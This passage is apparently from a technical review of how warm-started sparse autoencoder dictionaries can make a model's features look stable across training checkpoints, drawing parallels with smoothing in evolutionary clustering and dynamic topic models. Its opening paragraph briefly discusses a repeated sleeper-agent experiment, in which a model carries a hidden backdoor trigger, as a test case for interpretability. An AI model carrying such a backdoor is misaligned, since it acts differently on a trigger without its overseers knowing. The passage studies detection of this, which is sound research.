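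Researchers who repeated the sleeper-agent experiment in 2025 found more direct evidence of this kind. They used a model with 33 million parameters trained on simple stories, and a crosscoder that read five points in the model instead of an SAE that read one. The main result held, and 71% of the active latents that moved most on both steps were relevant to the sleeper agent. This figure is not comparable with the original 12%, because half of the training examples contained the trigger and they used a different rule for relevance. They also noticed that the procedure produces two dictionaries at F, one from each path. Both describe the same model on the same data and descend from the same original dictionary. Yet some latents with the same number were relevant in one and irrelevant in the other, so the result of a refit depended on where it started.

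### Why so little refitting seems to be enough

The refits in these studies are short, and a 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B seemed to show that short refits are adequate. Researchers further trained a dictionary from the original model on 5 million activations from the version fine-tuned for chat. The refitted dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with fewer active latents per token.

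The result depends on the model having changed little. Even without a refit, the original dictionary worked well on the chat model, except on the fewer than 1% of activations that were unusually large. The transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed much more during fine-tuning. The experimenters did not check whether the adapted latents were as easy to interpret as those of a dictionary trained from scratch. The experiment shows that a little extra training can be enough to repair a dictionary that already nearly fits, which is much easier than following a model through its early training.

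### Checking that latents keep their identity

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) relies on that 2024 result for MMDiff, a method for studying how a language model changes when developers train it to take images as well as text. MMDiff starts from a published dictionary for the language model and refits it on the image-and-text model's activations from 50,000 pairs of images and questions. It then selects latents that respond to images and whose decoder cosine with the original is in the lowest quarter. The paper applies MMDiff to three models, including PaliGemma 2, which is built on Gemma-2-2B.

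Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, an earlier paper on the same approach, that the warm start "ensures continuity" with the language model's features. They compared four ways of fitting the dictionary to LLaVA-MORE, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Unexplained variance is 1 minus explained variance, so lower is better.

| Starting values | Activations used for fitting | Refit budget | Unexplained variance |
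|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's dictionary | Text tokens only | 3.2 million tokens | 0.005 |
| Language model's dictionary | Image tokens only | 28.4 million tokens | 0.037 |
| Language model's dictionary | Text and image tokens | 31.6 million tokens | 0.032 |
| Random | Text and image tokens | 31.6 million tokens | 0.050 |

The effect of the warm start is the difference between the last two rows, 0.032 against 0.050. The text-only dictionary, which both papers use to look for changes, has no cold-started counterpart. The randomly started dictionary also had a small training budget, about a tenth of what Xu and colleagues gave the first dictionary in their chain. The control shows that a warm start is better when training is short, but it does not show which start gives the more accurate account of change.

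Comparing latents by number assumes that the warm start preserves their identity. Batra and colleagues tested this assumption on PaliGemma 2. For each of about 426,000 latents across 26 layers, they compared the new decoder direction with the original direction of the same number and with the best match anywhere in that layer's original dictionary. They classed 96.41% of latents as preserved, 3.36% as rotated in place and 0.23% as newly emerged. None had moved to another number. They conclude that tracking latents by number is valid here.

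The test shows that the refit did not shuffle the latents. But it compares only the two dictionaries' directions, so a refit that barely changed the dictionary would pass even if the model had swapped the directions of two features.

One of MMDiff's two criteria selects the latents with the lowest quarter of cosines, so some latents will always count as strongly rotated, even if the model barely changed. In PaliGemma 2, the cut-off was a cosine of 0.881, and about 85,000 latents met both criteria. The matching test classed only about 15,300 latents in the whole dictionary as anything other than preserved, so at least four-fifths of the latents that MMDiff treats as altered count as preserved under the matching test.

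Refitting alone accounts for some of the rotation. Batra and colleagues refitted eight layers of PaliGemma 2 a second time from the same warm start, changing only the random seed and the order of the data. Latents with the same number had an average cosine of 0.93 between the two refits, and about 16% were below 0.9, although the model was identical. If each refit added independent noise, the average cosine between one refit and a noise-free result would be about 0.96. This noise is too small to explain why the average latent fell below 0.881, but it could move many borderline latents across the threshold. The ten spatial latents that Batra and colleagues study most closely were more reproducible, with an average cosine of 0.98.

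In the same comparison, 0.44% of latents best matched a latent with a different number, whereas none had relocated between the original dictionary and its refit. The two tests may define relocation differently, so the contrast is only suggestive. One would expect it if each refit stays closer to the shared starting point than to the other refit.

Rotation is still a useful signal. Batra and colleagues selected latents that were more active on questions about spatial relations, then removed their directions from the model. When they chose latents without the rotation criterion, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on spatial questions and by 24 to 26 points on general questions about images. With the full set of criteria, it fell by 12.3 points on spatial questions and 0.1 points on general ones. Removing random latents lowered accuracy on spatial questions by only 0.5 points. The rotation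 criterion evidently excludes latents that the model needs for everything, though this could be partly because refits leave such latents in place for reasons unrelated to the model's training.

Batra and colleagues also trained a dictionary for LLaVA-MORE from a random start. Its latents' numbering didn't correspond to the original dictionary's, so they chose latents only by activity on spatial questions. The top ten were all in one early layer and active on every test example, and removing them had almost no effect on accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that comparing dictionaries is necessary. But they could have matched the new dictionary's latents to the original's by similarity and then applied the rotation criterion, so the result doesn't show that the warm start is necessary.

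Their most direct evidence of a change in the model comes from using one dictionary on two checkpoints. They removed the same ten spatial directions from PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning, the stage that trains a model to respond to requests. The average accuracy loss was about three times as large after tuning. Removing a latent associated with "facing" raised accuracy by 3.27 points before tuning and lowered it by 6.86 points afterwards. Some of the difference may arise because the earlier checkpoint was worse at the task and had less accuracy to lose. But the directions were identical in both tests, so the comparison doesn't depend on how far a refit allowed the latents to move.

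## Why a warm-started fit stays near its starting point

None of the studies of warm-started dictionaries measured how much of a latent's apparent stability came from its starting values. The argument that some of it did has four premises:

1. Many different dictionaries fit the same activations almost equally well.
2. A short refit ends at one that lies near its starting point.
3. The usual quality scores do not show that this has happened.
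4. Researchers read the resulting similarity as a fact about the model.

If all four are true, a chain of warm-started dictionaries will look continuous whether or not the model is. How far they hold varies between studies, mainly with dictionary size and refit budget.

### Many dictionaries fit almost equally well

The starting values affect which dictionary a fit finds, since SAEs fitted to the same activations from different random starts learn partly different latents. Besides the 42% overlap on Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, fitted to Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. They also trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose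 attribute these differences to the loss function, which has many local optima. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) similarly describes several basins of equal loss, with different starts leading to different basins.

Some researchers reply that better-designed SAEs agree more. *Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritise consistency between runs, and reports high consistency with suitable choices such as the top-k design. Brzozowski and Chung brought dictionaries closer together by requiring the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder weights to equal one. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation, which improved agreement between dictionaries by 17.6% over the average of six SAE designs. These gains may not carry over to other settings. Paulo and Belrose found that top-k SAEs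 depended more on the seed than older designs did, even at equal sparsity.

Larger SAEs seem to share a much smaller fraction of their latents across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), SAEs shared 91.8% of their latents with an SAE from another seed when they had 512 latents, 87.0% when they had 4,096, and 54.5% when they had 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents per token. The first premise is therefore weak for small dictionaries and strong for dictionaries of the size researchers usually fit to language models.

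As Gerasimov and colleagues argue, two dictionaries whose latents don't match one to one may still describe much of the same structure. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, mapped how latents at one layer of Pythia-70M influence latents at the next, then tried to rebuild one run's map from another's. Between seeds, pairing latents one to one scored 0.22, where 1 is exact, while writing each latent as a combination of several from the other run scored 0.57. A warm-started dictionary inherits its predecessor's way of dividing the shared structure into latents.

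### What a short refit leaves in place

The second premise follows from how gradient descent works. Take one parameter of the tool, θ, whose best value at the new checkpoint is θ*. Near that value, the loss is approximately quadratic:

loss = (h/2)(θ − θ*)²

The curvature h measures how steeply the loss rises as θ moves away from θ*. A step of gradient descent with step size η changes θ to

θ − ηh(θ − θ*)

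so each step multiplies the remaining error, θ − θ*, by 1 − ηh. If the refit starts from the previous checkpoint's value θ₀ and runs for k steps, the fraction of the starting error that it keeps is

r = (1 − ηh)ᵏ

Now suppose the researcher had instead run the fit to completion, but with a penalty of weight p for leaving the starting point:

(h/2)(θ − θ*)² + (p/2)(θ − θ₀)²

The minimum of this expression keeps a fraction p/(h + p) of the starting error. Setting that fraction equal to r gives

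p = hr/(1 − r)

When ηhk is small, r is about 1 − ηhk and p is about 1/(ηk). Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a penalty on change, and halving the number of steps roughly doubles the penalty's weight. Researchers who cluster data over time often choose this weight explicitly, whereas with a warm start the refit budget sets it implicitly.

The equivalence is well known in statistics. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) credits Christopher Bishop with showing in 1995 that early stopping and a squared penalty lead to similar solutions in linear regression, and notes that the same reasoning applies when the start is not zero. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) has the result closest to a chain of dictionaries. It establishes the same equivalence for a series of linear regression tasks in which each fit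 starts from the last estimate and stops early. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) adds that the match is exact only if each parameter has its own penalty. Separate penalties are needed because p depends on h.

With η = 0.01 and k = 1,000, the results differ greatly between parameters:

| Curvature h | Starting error kept, r | Equivalent penalty, p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.00004 |
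| 0.1 | 37% | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.095 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.1 (limiting value) |

A parameter with a curvature of 1 ends almost exactly at its new best value. A parameter with a curvature of 0.01 covers only a tenth of the distance to its new best value and would need about 46,000 steps to cover 99%. At zero curvature, the loss is flat and the parameter never moves.

In an SAE, curvature depends on how often a latent is active. If activations are held fixed, the curvature of the reconstruction error along a latent's decoder direction is twice the average of z² over all tokens, where z is the latent's activation, including tokens where z is zero. If two latents are equally strong when active, but one is active a hundred times less often, its curvature is a hundred times lower. A refit could then track the common latent almost perfectly while leaving the rare one close to where it started.

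Warm starts work well for compressing activations for two reasons. Where curvature is low, the error from staying near the starting point adds little to the reconstruction loss. Most features also probably change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so staying near the start is usually correct. But researchers studying training also need to detect the exceptions, and a rare feature adds little to the average error even if its change is the most important one in the run.

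### A jump that looks like a drift

Applied repeatedly, the same formula turns one abrupt change into a gradual one. If every refit keeps a fraction r of the remaining error, the value at checkpoint t is

θₜ = (1 − r)θ*ₜ + rθₜ₋₁

This is exponential smoothing, a standard method for removing short-term variation from a series of measurements. Suppose that a parameter's best value jumps from 0 to 1 between two checkpoints and then stays there. After n refits, the tool's value is 1 − rⁿ. With r = 0.9, it develops as follows:

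| Refits since the jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool's value | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The tool needs seven refits to cover just over half the jump. With checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, a change that the model made within 1,000 steps would appear to take more than 20,000. The tool's movements also shrink with each refit, from 0.10 to 0.09 to 0.081, as they would if a feature were slowly settling into its final form.

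Cosine similarity hides the jump even more, because 1 − cos grows roughly with the square of the angle between two directions. In the earlier example, a jump of 0.35 counted as a discontinuity. If the first refit moves the decoder direction only a tenth of the way along a straight line to its new position, the measured change is about 0.003. The checkpoint with the largest real change in the run would then appear to have changed unusually little.

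Brief changes are harder to detect. If a feature shifted at one checkpoint and returned to its old direction by the next, the tool's fit would move by 0.10 and then drift back over the following refits, so the researcher would see only a small wobble.

### What the quadratic leaves out

The derivation gives a reason to expect a pull towards the starting point, but it cannot predict the size of that pull in a real SAE. Most SAE training uses an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. This speeds up parameters with small gradients, so rare latents should move further than the formula implies. Adam only partly offsets the slow movement, because it rescales parameters one at a time, and the flattest directions in a dictionary may involve many parameters at once, such as when several latents rotate together within the subspace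 they share.

Gradient noise also moves parameters. Each step uses a random batch of activations, so a parameter with zero curvature would wander in practice. A researcher could therefore see false drift as well as false continuity in the same dictionary. Holding decoder directions at length one matters less. It confines them to a sphere, but a small step along the sphere covers nearly the same distance as an unconstrained one.

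Sparsity can make the problem worse. A latent learns only from tokens on which it is active. One of SAE-Track's later refits used 15 million tokens, so a latent active on one token in 100,000 would be active only 150 times. Sparsity also gives the loss abrupt steps that a quadratic lacks. In a top-k SAE, a small change in the scores can swap one active latent for another. Li found that removing one latent at one layer of a Pythia model changed the set of active latents at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. A small change in a model could therefore alter when a latent fires even if its decoder direction stayed the same.

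Finally, an SAE's loss has many minima, unlike a quadratic. If the best dictionary for a new checkpoint lies in a different basin from the starting point, the refit may have to pass through worse dictionaries to reach it, and extra steps may not get it there. In this respect, the formula understates the influence of the starting point.

Experiments suggest that a shared starting point can still influence SAEs after ordinary training. Brzozowski and Chung examined archetypal SAEs, which constrain each decoder direction to stay close to the data and had seemed unusually consistent between runs. Those runs had all started from the same cluster centres. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the same start to an ordinary top-k SAE on a vision model, the average cosine distance between runs was 0.068, compared with 0.243 for archetypal SAEs and 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. The share of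 variance explained was nearly the same, at 0.570 against 0.573 for random starts. On Pythia-160M, the shared start also brought dictionaries closer together, but the share of variance explained was slightly lower, at 0.914 against 0.937.

Li's results, by contrast, suggest that a long fit can lose the influence of its random starting values. Two of Li's runs had the same starting values but saw the data in different orders. When Li allowed only the second run's active latents in the reconstructed map, the score fell by 0.34, almost as much as the 0.38 between runs with different starts. By this measure, sharing a start made the two runs only slightly more alike. However, Li's fits used about 200 million activations, roughly 13 times as many as SAE-Track's later refits, and began from random values instead of a fitted dictionary. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a short refit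 that begins at a good solution.

### Good scores without learned directions

The third premise would fail if a dictionary that stayed near its starting point scored badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much the usual scores depend on learned directions by preventing SAEs from learning them. They fitted SAEs to two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens for each. In the frozen-decoder baseline, they kept every decoder direction at its random initial value and trained only the rest of the SAE. In the soft-frozen version, they trained the decoder too, but after every step they pulled back any direction whose cosine with its initial value had fallen below 0.8. In a third baseline, they froze the encoder, so random weights determined which inputs each latent responded to.

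They compared the results on explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. To score interpretability, one language model described what a latent responded to, and another used the description to predict which passages would activate it. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single most relevant latent identifies a property of the text, such as its sentiment or programming language, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents changes one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

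The following results are for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents per token. All the SAEs began from directions drawn uniformly at random.

| Lowest cosine allowed with the initial direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
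| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

With a limit of 0.80, the SAE did as well as the fully trained one on causal editing, but its explained variance was 0.067 lower. Its interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature direction chosen independently of the starting values would have less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents.

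However, the soft-frozen decoder was only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its initial value can have a new component 0.6 times its full length, and even a cosine of 0.95 leaves room for a component of 0.31. This new component helped raise explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691. The encoder was also free to adapt. The experiment shows that small movements of the decoder, together with a trained encoder, are enough for good scores. This matters for warm starts because a refit could accommodate a change in the model mostly through its encoder, and a comparison of decoder directions would miss the change.

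SAEs without any such limit also scored well before their directions had moved far. In one run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training (it ended at 0.86), while most decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. That 5% is 25 million tokens, more than is used for any refit in SAE-Track, although the models and dictionaries differ.

Explained variance was significantly lower for frozen or soft-frozen SAEs than for fully trained ones in all 30 comparisons, with three seeds each. The difference was significant in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. This is a serious objection to the premise, because a careful researcher could detect a dictionary that had learned too little. But the researcher would need a fully trained SAE on the same activations. Someone with only a warm-started chain would have nothing to compare a value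 such as 0.785 with. A warm-started dictionary also begins from directions fitted to a similar model, so it should reconstruct better than one tied to random directions. In the test on LLaVA-MORE, it explained more variance than a cold-started dictionary with the same budget.

Artificial data with known features show more clearly that an SAE can score well without learning the correct directions. When three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, some features were much rarer than others, which might explain the failure. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also tried features that were all equally common. The same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with one recovering 3 of 3,200. The top-k design recovered 99.9%, so an SAE can both reconstruct the data well and learn the correct directions. That advantage did not carry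 over to Gemma-2-2B, where frozen versions of the top-k SAE remained competitive with the fully trained one.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a similar failure on different artificial data. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a learned direction and the closest true feature was only 0.5–0.7, and far more latents were active than features were present. The other standard scores may not reveal such failures either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) audited the scores in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests. Two of the scores failed several checks at their standard settings, and the others were noisier and less able to tell SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

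### Reconstruction settles before directions do

Researchers often stop a refit when the loss levels off, but Liu found in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* that the directions can take much longer to settle. Liu trained SAEs with different seeds on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113 and measured the average cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest counterpart in another run. Random dictionaries also score above zero on this measure, because the best of many random matches will be somewhat similar, so Liu calculated the score expected by chance as a baseline.

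Reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but agreement between top-k dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level. Liu also checked this difference in timing on three Pythia models. A companion paper, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that reconstruction can appear converged while agreement between decoders is still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised the agreement between directions, but agreement in the latents' activations and functions lagged behind.

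These results partly weaken the first premise. If dictionaries from different seeds keep moving closer together, some of their disagreement comes from stopping too soon. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased overlap. But the results strengthen the second premise, because starting values then matter most in the short training runs that make warm starts attractive. The directions might not stop changing until training has run about fifty times longer than the loss takes to level off.

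Agreement can also be high when the directions have not settled. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, agreement between runs rose to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without restarts. Liu attributes the peak to the training procedure rather than to any structure the SAEs had learned.

Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Liu tested warm starts across checkpoints. Korznikov and colleagues used one fixed checkpoint of each model and random starting directions. They showed that an SAE can score well while its decoder stays near its start, but not that this happens in warm-started SAEs. Liu compared separate runs on unchanged models and showed only that a flat loss curve is poor evidence that directions have stopped moving. A warm-started dictionary might settle faster because it begins near a good solution, but it might also stay in a basin that a cold start would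 never have reached.

### From similar dictionaries to a stable model

Shared starting points have already caused problems of interpretation outside the study of training. This happened with archetypal SAEs, whose consistency had looked like a benefit of their design.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched latents from SAEs on successive layers of Gemma 2 by the similarity of their encoder and decoder weights. It followed 100 features through 16 layers to study how their meanings persist or change. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and shared a random seed, which may explain part of the similarity between their weights.

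The study also checked the matches without relying on weights, by having a language model judge whether the written descriptions of matched latents had the same meaning. A shared start may lead two SAEs to give the same number to the same feature, but this doesn't make the feature less real. The same defence applies to warm starts, which can keep true counterparts together and spare researchers an unreliable matching step.

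The fourth premise therefore applies only to conclusions that rest on the dictionaries' weights or numbering alone, such as SAE-Track's curves of decoder directions and the finding that 96.41% of latents in PaliGemma 2 were preserved. The argument is much weaker against SAE-Track's direct comparison of activations at different checkpoints, and against the sleeper-agent experiments in which strengthening a latent changed what the model wrote.

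## Smoothing and fidelity in clustering and topic models over time

Years before anyone fitted SAEs to checkpoints, researchers who grouped changing data had to decide how closely each new result should resemble the last. Many added a separate, weighted term to their method to favor continuity. *Evolutionary clustering* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2006) gave this approach its general form.

Clustering divides objects into groups of similar members. In evolutionary clustering, the objects mostly stay the same while the data about them change, as when bloggers link to different blogs from month to month. At each time t, the method looks for the clustering Cₜ with the lowest total cost:

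total cost = (1 − α) × (misfit of Cₜ to the present data) + α × (departure of Cₜ from the past)

The first term measures fidelity and the second enforces smoothing. With α = 0, each month's clustering ignores the others, and as α approaches 1 the clusters hardly change. (Some papers attach α to the present instead. Here it is always the weight on the past.)

For k-means, which describes each cluster by the average position of its members, Chakrabarti and colleagues defined the departure term by pairing each cluster centre with the nearest earlier centre and adding up the distances. Chi, Song and colleagues, in *On Evolutionary Spectral Clustering* (2009), object that a small movement can change the pairing, and that the movement of a fleet of vehicles driving in formation would count as a large change even though the groups stayed the same. Measuring change by decoder directions has the same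 weakness when all of a model's activations rotate together.

Chi and colleagues propose two replacements. The first, preserving cluster quality, applies today's clustering to yesterday's data and counts the misfit there as the departure. The second, preserving cluster membership, ignores yesterday's data and compares the two clusterings directly:

departure = k − Σ nᵢⱼ² / (nᵢ mⱼ)

Here k is the number of clusters, nᵢ is the size of present cluster i, mⱼ is the size of earlier cluster j, and nᵢⱼ is the number of objects in both. The departure is zero if the two clusterings are identical.

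The two versions behave differently when several clusterings fit equally well. Chi and colleagues placed 800 points in four groups, one in each quadrant of a plane, added fresh noise at each of 50 time steps, and asked for only two clusters. A horizontal cut and a vertical cut were about equally good. The membership version switched between them much less often than the quality version did. That stability was appropriate because only the noise had changed, but the cut it kept was arbitrary. It would have been wrong to treat the stable pair of clusters as a discovery about the data, which had four groups.

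A warm start is closer to the membership version because it passes on the old solution rather than the old data. Zhao, Yan and Shi (2021) warn in *Evolutionary Robust Clustering Over Time for Temporal Data* that comparing new clusterings with old ones can carry an early mistake forward.

### Why researchers smooth

Without smoothing, noise can look like change. *Evolutionary Clustering of Streaming Trajectories* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which twelve moving objects form two clusters of six. At the second of three moments, two objects move unusually, and ordinary clustering returns three clusters, then the original two again at the third. A smoothed method returns the same two clusters throughout. Removing odd data beforehand would rarely have the same effect, because in two real datasets, 88.9% and 75.9% of the trajectories that caused sudden changes in the clusters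 were within the speed limit, and over 96% in both counted as normal points.

The clustering algorithm can also produce false changes. In their survey *Clustering Evolving Networks*, Hartmann, Kappes and Wagner (2014) explain that many algorithms settle on different local optima for nearly identical snapshots. A researcher who clusters each snapshot separately and then tracks the clusters may find many change points that reflect only the algorithm. Cold-started dictionaries have the same problem.

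Smoothing can also improve accuracy. Chi and colleagues simulated a network of 128 nodes in four communities, with 30% of nodes changing community at each step. Both smoothed versions assigned nodes more accurately than separate clustering. When only 10% of nodes moved, pooling all the data so far was even more accurate for the first few steps, until the old data became misleading. That advantage disappeared when the network had more links per node and its communities were easier to see. Past data therefore help most when the present data are noisy and little has changed.

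This argument applies only partly to checkpoints. The links between blogs in a past month are fixed, but a researcher can run more text through a saved checkpoint. Doing so reduces sampling noise without using information from the previous checkpoint, although rare features may need much more text. The fit would still be unstable, but there are remedies other than smoothing. Hartmann and colleagues report that Hopcroft and colleagues clustered each snapshot several times, with the nodes in different orders, and tracked only the clusters that kept reappearing.

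Whether smoothing is appropriate also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Li, Chen and colleagues want smoothing that "prevents abrupt changes in clusters", which makes sense for finding common traffic patterns. But someone investigating the two unusual vehicles would want to see the brief third cluster.

### How much weight the past should have

Chi and colleagues gave the past a weight of 0.1 in their experiments. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary and leave open whether a correct weight exists. In *Adaptive Evolutionary Clustering*, Xu, Kliger and Hero (2018) derive one by treating the problem as estimation. They assume that every pair of objects has a true similarity, which each snapshot measures with noise, and they smooth the measured similarities before clustering.

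Take a single similarity whose present true value is ψ. The new measurement has noise variance σ², and the previous estimate differs from ψ by δ. If the previous estimate was accurate, δ is the true change since then. The smoothed estimate is

new estimate = α × (previous estimate) + (1 − α) × (new measurement)

The previous estimate contributes an error of αδ, and the new measurement contributes random error with variance (1 − α)²σ². The expected squared error is therefore

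(1 − α)²σ² + α²δ²

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives −2(1 − α)σ² + 2αδ² = 0, so the best weight is

α* = σ² / (σ² + δ²)

With σ² = 1, the best weight is 0.8 for a small change of δ = 0.5 and about 0.04 for a jump of δ = 5. The table gives the expected squared error for several weights.

| Weight on the past, α | Error when δ = 0.5 | Error when δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
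| 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 6.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 16.04 |

A weight of 0.8 cuts the error to a fifth in quiet periods, but at the jump it makes the error 16 times as large as with no smoothing. A fixed weight chosen for ordinary conditions therefore gives its largest errors when something important happens. The error then shrinks only gradually, as it does after a jump in a chain of short refits.

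The formula cannot be used directly because σ² and δ are unknown. Xu, Kliger and Hero estimate them by assuming that all pairs within one cluster have the same true similarity, as do all pairs that link the same two clusters. The average similarity in each group of pairs then estimates the true value, and the spread estimates the noise. The method starts with the previous clusters, estimates α, clusters again and repeats. One to three rounds are usually enough.

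They scored the results with the Rand index, the share of pairs of objects that a clustering correctly puts together or keeps apart. The table compares three versions of their method.

| Data | No smoothing | Fixed weight of 0.5 | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated groups that drift into each other | 0.899 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| Four simulated flocks that scatter and regroup as two | 0.767 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
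| Phones near one another at MIT over 46 weeks | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.893 |

Even the fixed weight was better than no smoothing in all three cases. These results are averages over all time steps, so they can hide large errors at a few of them. The adaptive weight had its biggest advantage over the fixed one with the flocks, which change most abruptly. Too much smoothing can be worse than none. On the drifting groups, an older method that averaged over the last eleven measurements scored 0.861 because it responded slowly when objects changed group.

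The estimated weight falls when the data change, so it can also be used to detect changes. In the phone data, it dropped around several dates when university terms began or ended. In a year of stock prices, it dropped sharply around the crash of late September 2008.

But Xu, Kliger and Hero use one weight for all the similarities at a given time, so a change in only a few of them barely affects it. Suppose that, of 10,000 tracked quantities with σ² = 1, 50 jump by 5 and the rest change by 0.5. The best common weight falls only from 0.80 to 0.73. The expected squared error for each of the 50 that jumped is then 13.3, compared with 0.96 if they had their own weight. An adaptive weight for a whole dictionary would likewise respond to a general reorganisation of the model but smooth over the appearance of a few new features.

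### Topics that take small steps

A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. In Blei and Lafferty's *Dynamic Topic Models* (2006), these lists change over time. Each word in topic k has a parameter β, the logarithm of its probability relative to a reference word. From one year to the next,

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + a random step with mean 0 and variance s²

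Since the steps are Gaussian, a change from one year to the next adds a penalty of (βₜ − βₜ₋₁)² / 2s² to the fit. This favours gradual change, because the penalty for moving by 1 in a single year is ten times the total penalty for moving by 0.1 in each of ten years. Unless the documents contain strong evidence of a jump, the fitted topic will spread the change over several years.

Later documents also affect earlier estimates. After a forward pass through the years, the method works backwards, replacing each year's estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and the following year's final estimate. The weight on the following year is V / (V + s²), where V is the uncertainty left after the forward pass. A sudden change of vocabulary in 1945 could therefore appear to begin in 1944 or earlier. In a forward chain of warm-started dictionaries, by contrast, a change can appear too late but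 not too early.

Blei and Lafferty fitted 20 topics to 30,000 articles from the journal *Science*, 250 a year from 1881 to 1999. They then tested how well the model predicted the next year's articles. It did better in every test than a static model of all previous years and a static model of the previous year alone. This is good evidence that topics change and that older articles remain useful, but not that the changes are gradual. Neither static model allowed for abrupt changes, and the one fitted to the previous year alone had only 250 articles to learn from.

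Some apparent findings of dynamic topic models are assumptions. *Scalable Generalized Dynamic Topic Models* (2018) describes a topic whose leading words are "engine", "electricity" and "wire" around 1900, and "devices", "gates" and "silicon" in modern articles. A dynamic topic model can show which words rose or fell within the topic, and roughly when. But the early and late lists count as one topic largely because the model's design links topic 7 in one year to topic 7 in the next, which is index tracking. A good fit shows that a gradual path between the two vocabularies is compatible with the articles, but other ways of linking them might be too.

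The model also assumes that all 20 topics exist in every year. If no article from 1881 discussed a topic, the model would still give that topic a vocabulary for 1881, based mainly on later years. A reader could tell when the topic began only from its share of documents, which would start near zero and then rise. The word lists alone would make the topic seem to have existed since 1881.

Some abrupt changes remain after smoothing. Blei and Lafferty also tracked the frequencies of single words, without topics, and still found sharp peaks for "Darwin", "Einstein" and "moon". A second method, based on wavelets, separated two spikes for "Einstein" in the 1920s. Strong evidence can outweigh the smoothing penalty, but weaker or rarer signals are less likely to.

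The random step is a modeling choice, and *Scalable Generalized Dynamic Topic Models* replaces it with other processes, including one intended for detecting events and others with longer or shorter memory. Different assumptions about how topics change could therefore lead to different histories of the same archive.

### Births, deaths and tests for change

Blei and Lafferty thought that modeling how topics appear and disappear was perhaps the most promising extension of their work. In clustering, later researchers used Dirichlet processes, prior distributions that don't fix the number of clusters in advance. *Evolutionary Clustering via Message Passing* (Arzeno and Vikalo, 2019) instead presents a method that detects cluster births and deaths directly. Each object chooses one object, possibly itself, as its exemplar, and objects with the same exemplar form a cluster, so these choices determine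 the number of clusters. Between adjacent time steps, the method adds a fixed penalty γ for every link to an exemplar that appears or disappears.

Unlike a squared penalty, this one does not grow with the distance moved, so spreading a jump over several steps does not reduce the total penalty. But γ still affects how many births the method reports. The objects in a cluster that lasts for one time step incur the penalty when they join and again when they leave, so with a large γ the method may miss the cluster even though the model allows births.

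Rieger and colleagues developed rolling topic models with a test for change. The model uses its recent topics to fit each new period, which keeps the topics comparable while their vocabulary adapts. The researchers use resampling to estimate how much a topic's words would appear to change under stable conditions, and they report a change only if the observed difference is larger.

This threshold serves the same purpose as the refitting noise in the definition of a discontinuity. But it does not undo smoothing, so the test could miss a jump that the fit had spread over several periods. The simulated stable data should also go through the same smoothed fit as the real data, or the threshold will apply to a different procedure.

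### Smoothing as a side effect

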